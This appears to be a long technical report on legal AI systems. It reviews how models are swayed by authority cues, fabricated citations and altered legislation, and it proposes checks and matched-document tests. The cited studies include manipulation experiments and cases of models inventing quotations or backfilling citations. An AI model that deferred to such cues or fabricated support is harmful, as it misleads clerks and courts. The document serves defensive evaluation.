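An older experiment, *J&H* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), isolated the effect of the speaker's title. It gave five models the facts of Chinese criminal cases and asked which of four crimes the defendant had committed. It then added a sentence saying that a pupil, layperson, law student, lawyer or judge thought it was one of the wrong crimes. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 67.1% to 54.7% with the pupil's opinion. Of the lawyer's and judge's opinions, one lowered it to 52.8% and the other to 47.8%, but the paper's list of prompts appears to swap the two, so it is unclear which had the larger effect. The accuracy of Farui, a legal model, fell from 84.9% to 74.3% with the pupil's opinion and to 66.0% and 55.5% with the two professionals' opinions.

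All five models did worse when a wrong answer was attributed to a legal professional than when it was attributed to a pupil. But for GPT-3.5, the pupil's opinion caused most of the decline, so naming a wrong answer had a substantial effect even without a sign of authority. These models are too old to show how strongly current ones respond to titles.

The newer evidence on framing comes from Chehak Malhotra and Aviral Dawar's workshop paper on 100 decisions of the Supreme Court of India. Kancelaria Skarbiec reports that a legally irrelevant authority cue changed the verdict in 37% of cases for Grok 4-3 and 33% for Llama 4. Describing the case in terms favorable to one side had a larger effect, changing the verdict in up to 100% of cases.

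These results resemble the lease dispute more closely than trivia results do, because a verdict depends on judgment and two competent lawyers might disagree about it. They are also harder to interpret, because in a close case a model can change its verdict when given the same prompt twice. Evaluators therefore have to subtract the rate of change between identical runs before attributing the remaining changes to the authority cue.

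The law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec also describes a study by Devadiga and Lakshman that used 180 bar-exam-style questions and contract clauses. Models abandoned a correct answer in 62.1% of cases when put under rhetorical pressure with no legal basis. The firm acknowledges that researchers usually study this as deference to the user, and that extending the finding to a document's author is an inference. That inference may not hold, because Kumar and Chopra's results show that the same model can respond very differently to a user and a source.

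### AuthorityBench: a citation with nothing behind it

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) presents the largest of these tests, AuthorityBench. The benchmark contains 220,564 prompts covering law, medicine, science and general knowledge. It pairs true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in all four combinations, and also presents each claim without a citation. Each citation gives only an author, a publication and a year, so the model never sees the source itself.

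The researchers tested seven models, four of them on a sample of about 15,000 prompts. Another model judged whether each response contained a hallucination. The table shows by how many percentage points a fabricated citation raised or lowered the error rate.

| Model | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +22.3 | −13.9 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | +19.6 | Between −6.5 and −13.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.0 | −6.5 |
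| Gemma 4 31B | +10.2 | A rise of at most 4.6 |
| Phi-4 Mini | +3.8 | A rise of at most 4.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.7 | A rise of at most 4.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +3.2 | No clear change |

Khurana and colleagues say that adding a fabricated citation to a true claim gave the highest error rate in every model. This cannot be right for Gemma 3 4B, which made errors on 24.1% of true claims with a fabricated citation but on 42.2% of false claims with no citation.

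The researchers interpret the errors on true claims as an effect of authority. But a model that deferred to a citation would accept the claim it supports, and would therefore be correct when the claim is true. In Llama, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku, fabricated citations increased errors on true claims and reduced them on false ones. That looks more like distrust, as though an odd citation made the model doubt the claim. The researchers suggest this explanation for false claims, saying that a citation may act as a credibility check in some models. The judge may also have counted as errors responses that accepted a true claim but invented details about its source.

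Law was the most robust of the four fields, with small and often insignificant effects. Khurana and colleagues suggest that low error rates left little room for an increase, which seems backward, since a low rate has more room to rise. They also suggest that legal citations have a distinctive style that makes models more careful, but they did not test this.

DeepSeek made errors on 7.0% of legal claims with a legal citation and on 35.7% of those with a citation from another field. Distrust could explain that gap too, because a medical journal is a strange source for a court's ruling. But a party trying to mislead a legal system would cite legal sources to avoid arousing suspicion.

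The publication's prestige hardly affected error rates, which differed by 0.5 to 3.7 points between the least and most prestigious of four tiers, with no consistent trend. The tiers for law came from a ranking of law journals, so the result does not show that models treat the Supreme Court and a county court alike.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Part of the apparent conflict may come from what the researchers counted. AuthorityBench reports error rates, whereas Kumar and Chopra's main measure counts only flips from right to wrong. An error rate can change little even when many answers flip. Suppose a citation turns 15 of a model's 100 answers from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. The error rate rises by only three points, although 27 answers have changed. The difference in measures can't explain the whole conflict, though, because Kumar and Chopra also measured overall wrong-answer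 rates, and the verified source raised those sharply in every model except Gemini.

The tasks also differed. In AuthorityBench, the prompt without a citation already contained the claim, so the comparison isolates the effect of the citation. Kumar and Chopra's main comparison adds both an endorsed answer and its claim of authority, which makes a larger effect likely. In their test with different wordings, which is the fairer comparison, Gemma still moved from about 13% to 67%.

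The amount of supplied text differs even more. An author's name and a year give the model almost nothing to reason from. A note states the answer, and an altered regulation gives a complete, apparently official argument for it. The strong effect of the altered regulations is therefore unsurprising, though an exact comparison isn't possible because the questions and models differed.

Results vary by model within each study, as Gemini's result on trivia shows, but the choice of model doesn't explain the conflict, because related models appear on both sides. Fabricated citations reduced GPT-5.4 mini's errors on false claims, while GPT-5.4 followed the verified source on 44.7% of the questions it had answered correctly. Gemma 4 models likewise showed a small effect on false claims in AuthorityBench and a large one on trivia.

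The findings on prestige are easier to reconcile because the studies made different comparisons. Khurana and colleagues compared journals with other journals, Hu and colleagues compared pupils with lawyers and judges, and Kumar and Chopra compared hedged with verified sources. A model could ignore journal rankings and still respond to the words "judge" or "verified".

These explanations are inferences, because the researchers did not vary the measure, task, text and model one at a time. Relying on AuthorityBench's finding that legal claims are robust would be unsafe in the lease dispute, because the landlord's brief states an answer and argues for it, which makes it more like the experiments with large effects.

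### When authority is a good reason

A lawyer could object that a model should defer to authority, because it would get the law wrong if it ignored who said something. A statute binds because a legislature enacted it, and a higher court's ruling can decide a case even if the lower court finds the reasoning weak.

The experiments support this objection. Correct legislation raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on EU law from 70.5% to 97.5%. Relevant provisions likewise raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the Chinese criminal cases from 67.1% to 79.8%. Making a model more suspicious can also be expensive. When Bronder added ten fields to a record, including one that marked it as unchecked, Claude Opus 5 still adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials, one more than before. But the number of correct answers taken from accurate records fell from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12. The added fields thus brought no visible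 protection and made the model less willing to use good information. (The study was small and changed several things at once.)

The model should respond to legal authority that the system has confirmed, not to the appearance of authority. If an appeals court that binds the clerk's court has ruled that accepting late rent waives an arrears clause, adding that judgment should change the answer, but adding the words "settled law" to the landlord's brief should not. An operator needs to test both, since a model that never changes its answer would pass the second test and fail the first. Kancelaria Skarbiec cites a National University of Singapore study in which legal models failed in both ways, responding to irrelevant variations and often failing to distinguish related statutory rules.

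An unchecked citation has some value as evidence. Lawyers usually cite real cases, so the five citations from the landlord's lawyer make it somewhat more likely that the argument has support. But one citation to a binding judgment may be stronger evidence than all five, and the system has to retrieve the judgments to establish whether any of them is binding. Until then, the answer should describe the point as the landlord's claim.

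### Comparing answers with and without authority language

An operator can check for undue deference by asking the model the same question twice, once with the original passages and once with the authority language removed from the parties' arguments. The experiments above use the same kind of comparison, but they do not show how well it works as a safeguard in a legal system.

The edit should keep every proposition and remove only the claim to authority. Statutes, contracts and judgments from official databases stay unchanged, as do the system's own labels. In the lease dispute, the edited passages might look like this:

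| Passage | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Lease, clause 14.4 | "Clause 14.1 does not apply to a tenant in arrears." | Unchanged |
| Statute | "Accepting late rent does not by itself waive a term of a lease." | Unchanged |
| Landlord's brief, page 1 | "Strict enforcement of arrears clauses is settled law." | "Courts strictly enforce arrears clauses." |
| Landlord's brief, page 5 | "Summary of binding authority: a tenant in arrears has no right to renew." | "A tenant in arrears has no right to renew." |
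| Tenant's brief, page 2 | "The landlord waived clause 14.4 by accepting late rent for years." | Unchanged |

If a brief cites a judgment that the system holds, both versions should include the relevant passage from the judgment itself. The edit then cannot remove a binding precedent, and any remaining difference comes from how the briefs describe the law.

Models also vary from run to run. Suppose a model gives its usual yes-or-no answer with probability $1-p$ and the opposite with probability $p$, whichever version it receives. The probability that one run of each version will disagree by chance is

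$$2p(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 5%, chance disagreement is 9.5%, which would give the clerk too many false alarms. With five runs of each version and a majority vote, it falls to about 0.2%, if the runs are independent. This takes ten model calls instead of one, so an operator might reserve the comparison for answers that rest on a party's argument or that someone intends to rely on in court.

When the majority answers differ, the system should show the clerk both answers and the words it removed. Suppose that with the original passages the model answers that courts will certainly reject the waiver argument, but with the edited ones it answers that the question is open. The clerk then knows that the certainty came from the landlord's wording and that she needs to find a judgment on waiver.

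Matching answers can both be wrong. The edited brief still contains the landlord's proposition that a tenant in arrears has no right to renew, and the model may accept it in both versions. To check for this, the operator can add a third version without briefs, so that the model answers from only the lease, the statute and any judgments. Removing the briefs also removes any legitimate arguments they contain.

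Editing out signs of authority can also go wrong. A list of phrases to delete will miss unfamiliar wording, and a language model that rewrites the passages may change their meaning. Removing "the Supreme Court held" from a sentence could turn an accurate report of a ruling into an unsupported assertion. Simple deletions that a person can review are safer than free rewriting.

### Other remedies

Asking about a specific clause takes little effort and is probably useful. The model can answer "What does clause 14.4 provide?" from the lease, without weighing both briefs as it might if asked "May the tenant renew?" The clerk can then ask separately whether the landlord accepted late rent and whether any court has ruled on waiver in such circumstances.

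The evidence that a narrow question helps is indirect. In the peer-review experiments by Collu and colleagues, hidden text had little effect when the reviewer gave a clear instruction. Chen and colleagues' older results point the same way. According to Kancelaria Skarbiec, a fake reference changed GPT-4's preference in 4% to 9% of cases when one answer was clearly better, and in 40% when the two answers were close. A narrow question may help by turning a close judgment into a clear one.

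The clerk can't ask about clause 14.4 unless she knows it exists. The system could help by listing every clause that refers to clause 14.1 and asking about each. Her questions should also avoid suggesting a conclusion, since "Why does clause 14.4 bar renewal?" assumes that it does.

The system can also require the model to support its claims with text from the cited source. If an answer says that courts enforce arrears clauses strictly, it must quote a court. If only the brief is available, the model must attribute the claim to the landlord. This would reveal that the five citations refer to judgments the system does not hold.

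But a model can write its reasons after settling on an answer. Khurana and colleagues cite a study by Dassen and colleagues in which models had added as many as 57% of the citations in RAG answers afterward. AuthChain also often succeeded even when the model had to explain how the documents supported its answer. Requiring reasons would not help with altered legislation either, because the model could quote the false provision accurately. Bronder's run with the checking tool suggests that access to a reliable source matters more than an instruction to give reasons.

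Comparing several models' answers can reveal disagreement, but taking a majority vote could produce more errors than using one model alone. Suppose an operator combines GPT-5.4, Gemma-4-26B and Grok-4.20, and each follows a wrong verified source at the rate Kumar and Chopra measured. If their errors are independent, at least two of the three will be wrong about 73% of the time, compared with 44.7% for GPT-5.4 alone. In practice, their errors will probably be correlated because they all read the same misleading passage.

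It would be better to have a person check whenever the models disagree. A model as resistant as Gemini-3.1-Pro would be valuable in such a group, but its result comes from trivia questions that it could answer from memory, which it could not do for questions about a private lease. Kumar and Chopra did not test combinations of models, and each extra model adds cost and sends the client's documents to another system.

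There is little evidence so far that more reasoning effort protects a model from authority signals. In Malhotra and Dawar's tests, as Kancelaria Skarbiec reports them, higher effort raised GPT-5.4's sensitivity to framing from 71% to 76%. If both figures cover all 100 decisions, the difference is only five cases and could be chance. Hu and colleagues inserted misleading elements from a similar crime, then asked older models to reason step by step through the elements of the crime at issue. The step-by-step reasoning made little difference, and for some models it slightly increased the damage. Molfetta and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning models are more likely to rationalize a false text than to question it. Operators may have other good reasons to pay for more reasoning on difficult legal questions.

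Operators of open models could in principle change the model itself. Kumar and Chopra removed the internal pattern linked to authority from Qwen3.5, which reduced its agreement with wrong sources on trivia from 42.7% to 5.2%. The method worked less well on three other models. GPT-OSS's agreement, for example, fell only from 59.9% to 44.0%, and Gemma's barely changed. General tests of knowledge and mathematics showed no loss of accuracy, but they were too small to rule out a loss of several points. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the altered models still used correct sources, which operators of a legal system would need to know before adopting the method.

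## Checking that citations exist, support the claim and still count

The five cases in the landlord's brief may show that courts strictly enforce arrears clauses, or they may not exist. To find out, someone has to look up each case, read the page the brief cites, and check whether later decisions or legislation have changed the law. Software is good at looking cases up but much less reliable at detecting when a page from the right case doesn't support the statement it's cited for.

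### The checks in order

The table combines what courts do when a citation looks suspicious with inferences from the studies below. No published test seems to cover the whole sequence.

| Check | What software can settle | What needs a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find each citation and the exact statement it supports | Where the citations are, if they follow a standard format | Which part of a long sentence a citation covers |
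| 2. Look it up in a trusted database | Whether the volume and page lead to a case with that name | Whether a mismatch is a slip or an invention |
| 3. Open the pinpoint | Whether the page exists and contains any quoted words | Which passage the writer meant, if the brief gives no page |
| 4. Compare the text with the statement | Very little, though a model can suggest which citations to read first | Whether the text supports the statement |
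| 5. Identify whose view the text gives | Whether the page belongs to the majority opinion or a dissent, if the database marks them | Whether a sentence is part of the ruling, a side remark or one party's argument |
| 6. Check the court, the date and later treatment | The court, the date, and any reversal or amendment on record | Whether the decision binds this court, and whether later law undermines it without saying so |

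The first check also has to establish a citation's role, because a case cited after "but see" is supposed to contradict the statement. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) used a language model to sort the case citations in a set of federal court opinions and a set of Supreme Court briefs. About 70% in each set directly supported a legal rule. The rest recorded a case's history or gave background, comparisons or contrary authority. The model agreed with legal experts on 83% of about 80 test citations, so a checker that relies on such a model will sometimes test a citation for the wrong thing.

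The third check is often impossible as it stands because the citation has no pinpoint, which was true of 77% of the case citations in Verma's set of briefs. The system can instead search the whole case for the most relevant passage, but it should tell the clerk that the software, not the lawyer, chose the passage.

### Looking up a case that may not exist

In July 2026, a federal court in Michigan showed how to do the second check. *Judge Faults Federal Government Lawyer for Apparent AI Hallucination* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces the order. A government lawyer had cited *Taylor v. Hott*, 724 F. App'x 387, 392 (6th Cir. 2018), with a quotation about immigration bonds. The court turned to page 387 and found the middle of a different case, about commercial arbitration. It then searched for a Sixth Circuit case called *Taylor v. Hott* and for any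 federal case containing the quoted words, and found neither.

Software can run the same three searches, by page, name and quotation. Running all three helps to distinguish invented citations from clerical errors. If the page is wrong but the name leads to a real case on the right subject, the lawyer probably mistyped a number.

*Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes a New York case in which Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein distinguished fabricated citations from other errors. He counted a citation as fabricated only if nobody could find the case by name, or if the case was not at the cited location and had nothing to do with the lawyer's point. He excluded real cases with a wrong page number, correct citations with a wrong case name, and real cases whose holdings the lawyer had completely mischaracterized, though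 he called this last group grossly misleading. A checking system should likewise report these errors separately, since a typing mistake and an invented case call for very different responses.

Typing mistakes in citations were common long before chatbots. When Liu and colleagues tested citation checkers on appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, one checker found more than ten errors that the lawyers had made themselves, such as typing volume 216 instead of 276.

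A failed search doesn't prove that a case is fake, because the database may be incomplete. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 citations from their briefs and could not find 2,854 of them, about 10%, in CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. Most of the missing ones used numbers issued by Westlaw or Lexis. Of the 132 genuine citations of this kind in their test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% as false and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. A citation like this should be reported as "not found" and then searched for in a commercial database.

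### How placement misleads

A citation can pass the first two checks and still mislead because of where the writer put it. The cases in the following examples and the series that reports them, the Example Reports (Ex.), are invented.

Suppose the landlord's brief reads, "A tenant in arrears may not renew, and accepting late rent does not change this. *Harrow v. Bell*, 31 Ex. 200, 207 (2009)." Page 207 supports the first half, but the case never mentions late rent, which is what the parties are arguing about. A model asked whether page 207 supports the sentence could easily answer yes. If the system splits the sentence into two claims and checks each one, the clerk will see that the claim about late rent has no source.

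Splitting sentences can also cause false alarms. *Gaps or Hallucinations?* (Hou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2024) describes compound citations, in which a writer combines the law from two cases to reach a conclusion. Suppose one case holds that only a clear act can waive a lease term, and another holds that accepting a late payment is not a clear act. Together they support a landlord's claim that accepting late rent did not waive the lease term, but neither does alone. Software that tests one source at a time would reject both citations, so it should also show a lawyer the claim beside all of its sources.

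A string citation can hide irrelevant cases behind a relevant one. The landlord might write that courts always enforce arrears clauses and cite *Harrow*, *Dunn v. Pike*, 44 Ex. 15 (2014), and *Lowe v. Carr*, 52 Ex. 610 (2018). But *Dunn* is about repairs, and *Lowe* is about the length of a notice period. A checker that looks for support anywhere in the string would pass all three. Reporting on each case separately would show that only *Harrow* is relevant, and one decision cannot establish what courts "always" do.

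Rewriting a string citation so that each case has its own claim makes it easier to check. Hou and colleagues give an example in which a judge cited three bankruptcy cases in a row, while a language model's own version of the paragraph gave each case a separate claim. They consider either form acceptable as long as the writer adds no false claims. A system that rewrites strings this way would have to check that the model did not make up the separate claims.

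A wrong page in a real case is harder to spot. Suppose the landlord cites *Marsh v. Teal*, 40 Ex. 88, 93 (2012), for the rule that accepting late rent is never a waiver. On page 93, the court calculates how much the tenant owed. The page repeats the words "late rent" and "lease", so it looks relevant. The ruling on waiver is on page 97, where the court says that waiver depends on whether the landlord objected to the late payments. A clerk who only confirmed that the case exists would miss that the cited page is wrong and that the right one partly favors the tenant.

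The tenant's lawyer could mislead too, by citing *Voss v. Crane*, 58 Ex. 300, 318 (2021), for the rule that years of accepting late rent waive an arrears clause. The rule does appear on page 318, but in a dissent, and the majority ruled for the landlord. If the database marks where each opinion begins, software can detect this without interpreting the text. Without those marks, a language model can check instead, but less reliably. In one of Verma's examples, GPT-5 accepted pages from a dissent as support for a rule about reading contracts against the party that drafted them, even though the dissent did not state the rule.

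Courts also summarize each side's arguments before ruling on them. The words "the landlord contends" may appear once, followed by two pages of argument that read like the court's own reasoning. Opening only the pinpoint page would then mislead a reader, so the system should supply the preceding pages too. Lawyers also have to watch for dicta, remarks that were unnecessary to the court's decision. If the *Harrow* court had added that a landlord who accepted late rent for ten years might lose, the tenant could quote the remark, but it would not bind a later court because nobody in *Harrow* had accepted late rent.

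### Finding the law for the right date

The last check fails if the system stores only the current text of each law. Under the statute in the lease example, accepting late rent does not by itself waive a term of a lease. Suppose this version took effect on January 1, 2026, and the old version treated twelve months of accepted late rent as a waiver. The landlord accepted late rent for years before the change. If the old version still governs those payments, the tenant may be able to renew, and a system that retrieved only the current text would miss the tenant's best argument.

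Under de Martim's test, a provision is in force on a given date if, by then, an official act had brought it into force and no later act had ended, suspended or replaced it. Retrieval therefore needs a dated history of each provision and a date for the question. For the lease, the relevant dates are when the landlord accepted the rent and when the tenant gave notice, not when the clerk typed the question.

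De Martim also recommends recording two kinds of time. Valid time is when a rule has legal effect, and transaction time is when the official system recorded it. Suppose a version has effect from $v_1$ until $v_2$, and the database lists it from $r_1$ until $r_2$. It is the right result for a question about date $t$, using the database as it stood on date $r$, if

$$v_1 \le t < v_2 \quad\text{and}\quad r_1 \le r < r_2$$

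If the database did not record the new section until January 20, a clerk who asked on January 10 about rent accepted on January 5 would have received the old text. The answer would have been legally wrong but would have matched the database, and a later reviewer can establish this only if the system kept both the date the section took effect and the date the database recorded it. A rule may also enter into force on one date and apply from another, and the European standard for identifying legislation stores those two dates separately.

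Reconstructing an old version of a law can take several steps because an amending act usually gives only the new wording. A chunk that reads "for 'twelve months' substitute 'two years'" is useless until software applies it and every other amendment to the earlier text in the right order.

Some legal changes don't alter a statute's text. If an appeals court ruled that the new section doesn't protect landlords who accepted late rent for more than a year, the section's wording would stay the same but its effect would change. The system would need a link from the section to the ruling. A later statute can also conflict with an earlier one without expressly repealing it. De Martim advises that software should rely on an official decision that recognizes the repeal or refer the question to a person, rather than silently treating the earlier law as repealed.

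De Martim did not test these proposals on a working system, and they require expensive data. As Liu and colleagues point out, CourtListener has no information on whether a decision is still good law, so a system built on free sources cannot make that check for cases.

### What three benchmarks measured

Verma tested 14 model configurations on the fourth check, whether a text supports a statement. Each received a paragraph with one citation marked, along with the cited page, or the whole case if the citation had no pinpoint, and had to classify the citation as "on point" or not. Some citations were genuine. In others, Verma had substituted a different case or changed only the page number.

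Models caught 93% to 100% of the citations that were changed to an unrelated case. Every substitute was a real case whose text the model had, so this figure doesn't measure how well models detect nonexistent cases. Detection fell to between 74% and 93% when the substitute was cited nearby in the same opinion. When only the page was wrong, models caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Even with high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 missed 40% of the page errors in opinions and 18% in briefs.

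The mistakes came with explanations convincing enough that a lawyer who read nothing else would have no reason to doubt them. Verma moved one citation to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the page as support for a rule about reading statements in context, and gave a supposed quotation that was not on the page. For roughly two thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, GPT-5 claimed that the page "expressly states" the point, or something similar.

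A simple text search could catch many of these errors. When the paragraph quoted the case word for word and GPT-5 accepted a wrong page, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time. The search would need to allow for brackets, omissions and scanning errors. Operators should run it first and use the model only for statements without quotations.

Verma also instructed the models to verify quotations and to check the specific page instead of the general topic. Detection of wrong pages rose by 10 to 28 percentage points for opinions and by 7 to 36 for briefs, but false alarms also rose, by 1 to 25 points. The true detection rates may be somewhat higher than measured, because a wrong page can support the statement by chance. Three legal analysts who reviewed a small sample agreed with 84% to 88% of Verma's labels.

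Liu and colleagues gave models search tools instead of the right page. Their benchmark has 1,300 excerpts, mostly from appellate briefs, and they tested the models on 390 of them. GPT-5 caught all the nonexistent citations and mismatched case names, 95.2% of altered quotations, 83.2% of misstated holdings and 52.8% of wrong pinpoints. Of the opinions that the models retrieved, 19.9% had no page numbers or no usable text.

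The perfect score on nonexistent citations probably overstates how well GPT-5 detects them. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers invented the report series named in these citations. The Michigan citation would have been harder to detect because it named a real series and a real volume.

Only 40.8% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained a real error. Claude Opus 4.8, working in the coding tool Claude Code, was right about 76.1% of the passages it flagged but found only 62.8% of the errors. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, although a typical excerpt had only two citations, and it reached its 30-step limit in 29.5% of the tests. The longest brief in the collection cites cases more than 1,000 times, so checking every citation this way could be slow and expensive.

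The third benchmark seems to contradict the others. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) found that "phantom citations" were the hardest errors for models to detect. They wrote 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court and gave seven models the full text of each decision. The models had to label each claim as supported, refuted or not found in the text.

The definitions account for most of the conflict:

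| Benchmark | The false citation | What the model received | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | An unrelated real case in place of the right one | The text of the unrelated case | 93% to 100% |
| Liu and colleagues | A case in a report series that doesn't exist | An excerpt and search tools | 58% to 100% |
| Demir and Canbaz | A claim that a decision discusses a precedent it never mentions | The full decision and no database | 24% to 95% |

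Demir and Canbaz's phantom precedent may be a real case. In the lease example, an equivalent would be claiming that *Harrow* followed *Marsh* when *Harrow* never mentions *Marsh*. The model has to read the whole decision and notice that the mention is missing, which is harder than seeing that a page about arbitration has nothing to do with immigration. A database lookup would not catch the error because both cases exist, but searching *Harrow* for the word "Marsh" would.

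The result also depends heavily on one older model, Llama 3.3, which caught only 24% of the phantoms. The other six averaged about 83%, almost the same as their 84% on claims about arguments that the court never addressed. The finding that models have trouble detecting missing support is more robust. Across all seven, models accepted 15.4% of claims absent from the decision, compared with 4.3% of claims the decision contradicted. They also mistook majority opinions for dissents, or the reverse, in about 14% of the claims designed to test this.

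Some of the supposed errors are debatable. One claim said an appeal involved "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only the number of the statute that makes this a crime, so the researchers labelled the claim as not found. A lawyer might well accept it. But a model that fills gaps from its own knowledge could also do so when the missing information matters, so a checker should have to point to the words it relies on.

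Demir and Canbaz suggest combining models, since there were only eight claims that all seven got wrong. But as with authority signals, a majority vote could do worse than one good model. At least four of the seven were wrong on 4.65% of the claims, while the best model was wrong on about 3%.

All three benchmarks rely mainly on errors that researchers or their software created. None tests citations that a lawyer chose in order to deceive a checker. Newer models than the ones tested are now available.

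### What gets through

Suppose a brief has 40 citations and four of them do not support their statements. A checker catches half of the bad citations and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. On average, it will flag two bad citations and 3.6 good ones, so the share of its flags that are right is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.5}{4 \times 0.5 + 36 \times 0.1} = \frac{2}{5.6} \approx 36\%$$

The other two bad citations pass. If each detection is independent, the chance of catching all four is $0.5^4$, or 6.25%. About 34 citations are not flagged, and roughly 6% of those are bad, compared with 10% before the check. A citation that passes is therefore a little safer than an unchecked one, but far from verified.

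The next table repeats the calculation with rates that Verma measured on briefs and assumes that all four errors are wrong pinpoints. "Page instructions" means the prompt that told the model to verify the specific page.

| Checker | Bad citations missed, out of 4 | False alarms, out of 36 | Flags that are right | Chance of catching all 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rates above | 2.0 | 3.6 | 36% | 6% |
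| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 53% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, page instructions | 0.9 | 2.6 | 55% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7 | 4.3 | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-5, page instructions | 0.4 | 8.1 | 31% | 69% |
| GPT-4o-mini, page instructions | 0.3 | 25.8 | 13% | 75% |

GPT-4o-mini is the most likely to catch every bad citation, but only because it flags about 30 of the 40 citations, which saves the reader very little work. Claude Opus 4.6 with page instructions raises few false alarms but will usually miss at least one bad citation.

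Detections are probably not independent in practice. If all four bad citations lead to pages on the right topic, a model that accepts one may accept the rest. In the extreme case, the checker would catch all four half of the time and none the other half. It would still miss two on average, but a clean report would be much weaker evidence that the citations are sound, because a brief with four bad ones would get a clean report half of the time, ignoring false alarms.

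Such a checker is best used to decide what to read first. If each cited page takes ten minutes to read, following up the 5.6 flags in the example takes just under an hour, while reading all 40 citations takes almost seven. The clerk should also read the few citations her answer depends on, whether or not the software flagged them. For the lease, those are the cases on waiver.

### When several documents repeat the same citation

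A lawyer can mistake a second pass by the same tool for an independent check. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who used Claude to write a brief. After a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft, the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. In May 2026, a federal judge in Louisiana found that seven quotations in the brief either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them.

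The same mistake can happen less visibly in a shared database. Suppose a chatbot invents *Grant v. Moss*, a case on late rent, and a lawyer cites it in a brief. A colleague copies the paragraph into a memo, two others reuse the memo in their own briefs, and the firm's system indexes all four documents. When the clerk asks about waiver, the system retrieves all four. She might reasonably take them as corroboration, but the other three only repeat the first, which took the case from a chatbot.

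Suppose 5% of unchecked citations are false. If four lawyers each found *Grant* by reading it in a law library, it would be almost impossible for all of them to be wrong, but if three copied the first, the chance that all four citations are false is still 5%. Even lawyers who never saw each other's work may not be independent sources, because two people who ask the same chatbot similar questions could receive the same invented case.

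Court orders could spread a false citation further. The incidents above all involve lawyers' filings, but Liu and colleagues note that judges have also used language models to draft. A judge might also sign an order that a party's lawyer prepared. If the order cited *Grant*, an official database would correctly label it as the work of a court, and anyone who searched for *Grant* would find a judge relying on it. This is an inference about how copying would work, but it shows why provenance labels cannot replace the second check, since they identify the source of an order without verifying the cases it cites.

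The system should therefore accept a case as real only when it has the decision itself or an official record of it. A mention in another document is weaker evidence. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 confirmed some citations that were missing from CourtListener by finding other opinions that cited them. This worked because all the missing citations were genuine, but the same method could have confirmed *Grant*.

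Software can help trace copies to their origin. Two documents that give the same wrong page, misspell a party's name in the same way or cut a quotation at the same words probably share a source. The system can group them and show the clerk one origin instead of several separate citations. A shared correct citation isn't evidence of a common source, since everyone who cites the case properly gives the same volume and page.

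A statement can still gain legal weight when courts knowingly repeat it. Liu and colleagues cite three decisions that call the use of fabricated citations an abuse of the adversary system. The phrase comes from a federal trial court in New York, and the other two courts quote it. The three decisions are therefore not independent evidence, but one of the later ones comes from a federal appeals court, whose approval gives the statement an authority that the trial court could not. A system should record both how many separate origins a claim has, so the clerk can judge whether a case is genuine, and which courts have adopted it, so the clerk can judge how much weight the case carries.

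## Testing a system with matched documents

Even with every safeguard in place, an operator doesn't know whether moving clause 14.4 would change the system's answer. The most direct way to find out is to write two versions of a document that have the same legal content but differ in one feature of the layout or citations, ask the same questions about each, and compare the answers.

### Writing a matched pair

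Each pair should differ in only one feature:

| Feature | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the exception | Clause 14.4 directly after clause 14.1 | The same words in a schedule at the end of the lease |
| Length of a string citation | One case between the rule and the exception | Ten cases that all make the same point |
| Footnote or body text | The exception in the main text of a brief | The same sentence in a footnote |
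| Decorative citation | A claim with no source | The same claim followed by a real case on another subject |

Before the test, a lawyer has to confirm that the change has no legal effect, because layout sometimes matters legally. If a lease's main clauses prevail over its schedules, moving clause 14.4 could change the tenant's rights. Some laws require certain terms, such as warranty disclaimers, to be conspicuous. Some American courts disregard an argument that a brief makes only in a footnote. If the lawyer would answer the question differently for the two versions, the pair doesn't belong in this test.

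It may belong in a second set, though. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) divide test changes into those that should alter a legal answer and those that should not. For the lease, the tester could delete clause 14.4, which should change the answer from no to yes. The tester also needs pairs of identical copies to measure how often answers change by chance.

The tester should never load both versions at once, because the system could answer a question about version B with the exception from version A. The files should also be in the formats the system normally handles, including scans. The tester can add a third version with neutral text of the same length in place of the ten citations, to separate the effect of the citations from the effect of their length.

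### Measuring each stage

The final answer doesn't show where a failure began. For that, the tester needs the system's logs and a measure for each stage.

| Stage | Measure |
|---|---|
| Extraction | Share of marked rules and exceptions that appear complete and in order in the extracted text |
| Chunking | Share of rules that have their exception in the same chunk |
| Model's input | Share of questions for which the exception reaches the model |
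| Citation | Share of answers that cite the controlling source, such as the lease and not a brief about it |
| Answer | Share of answers that match the lawyer's answer |
| Comparison of versions | Flip rate: the share of questions whose answer changes between versions |

Correctness and the flip rate need separate measures because a system that misses the exception in both versions is wrong twice but never flips.

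Measuring these things directly is better than using a substitute. Singh and colleagues report that only 7.7% of an ordinary splitter's cuts in India's criminal procedure code fell at a section boundary, compared with 100% for StrucChunk. But a splitter could score 100% on that measure and still separate a rule from an exception in the next section. They also say StrucChunk preserved 97.6% of the code's 1,131 cross-references, but their results table counts only 42.

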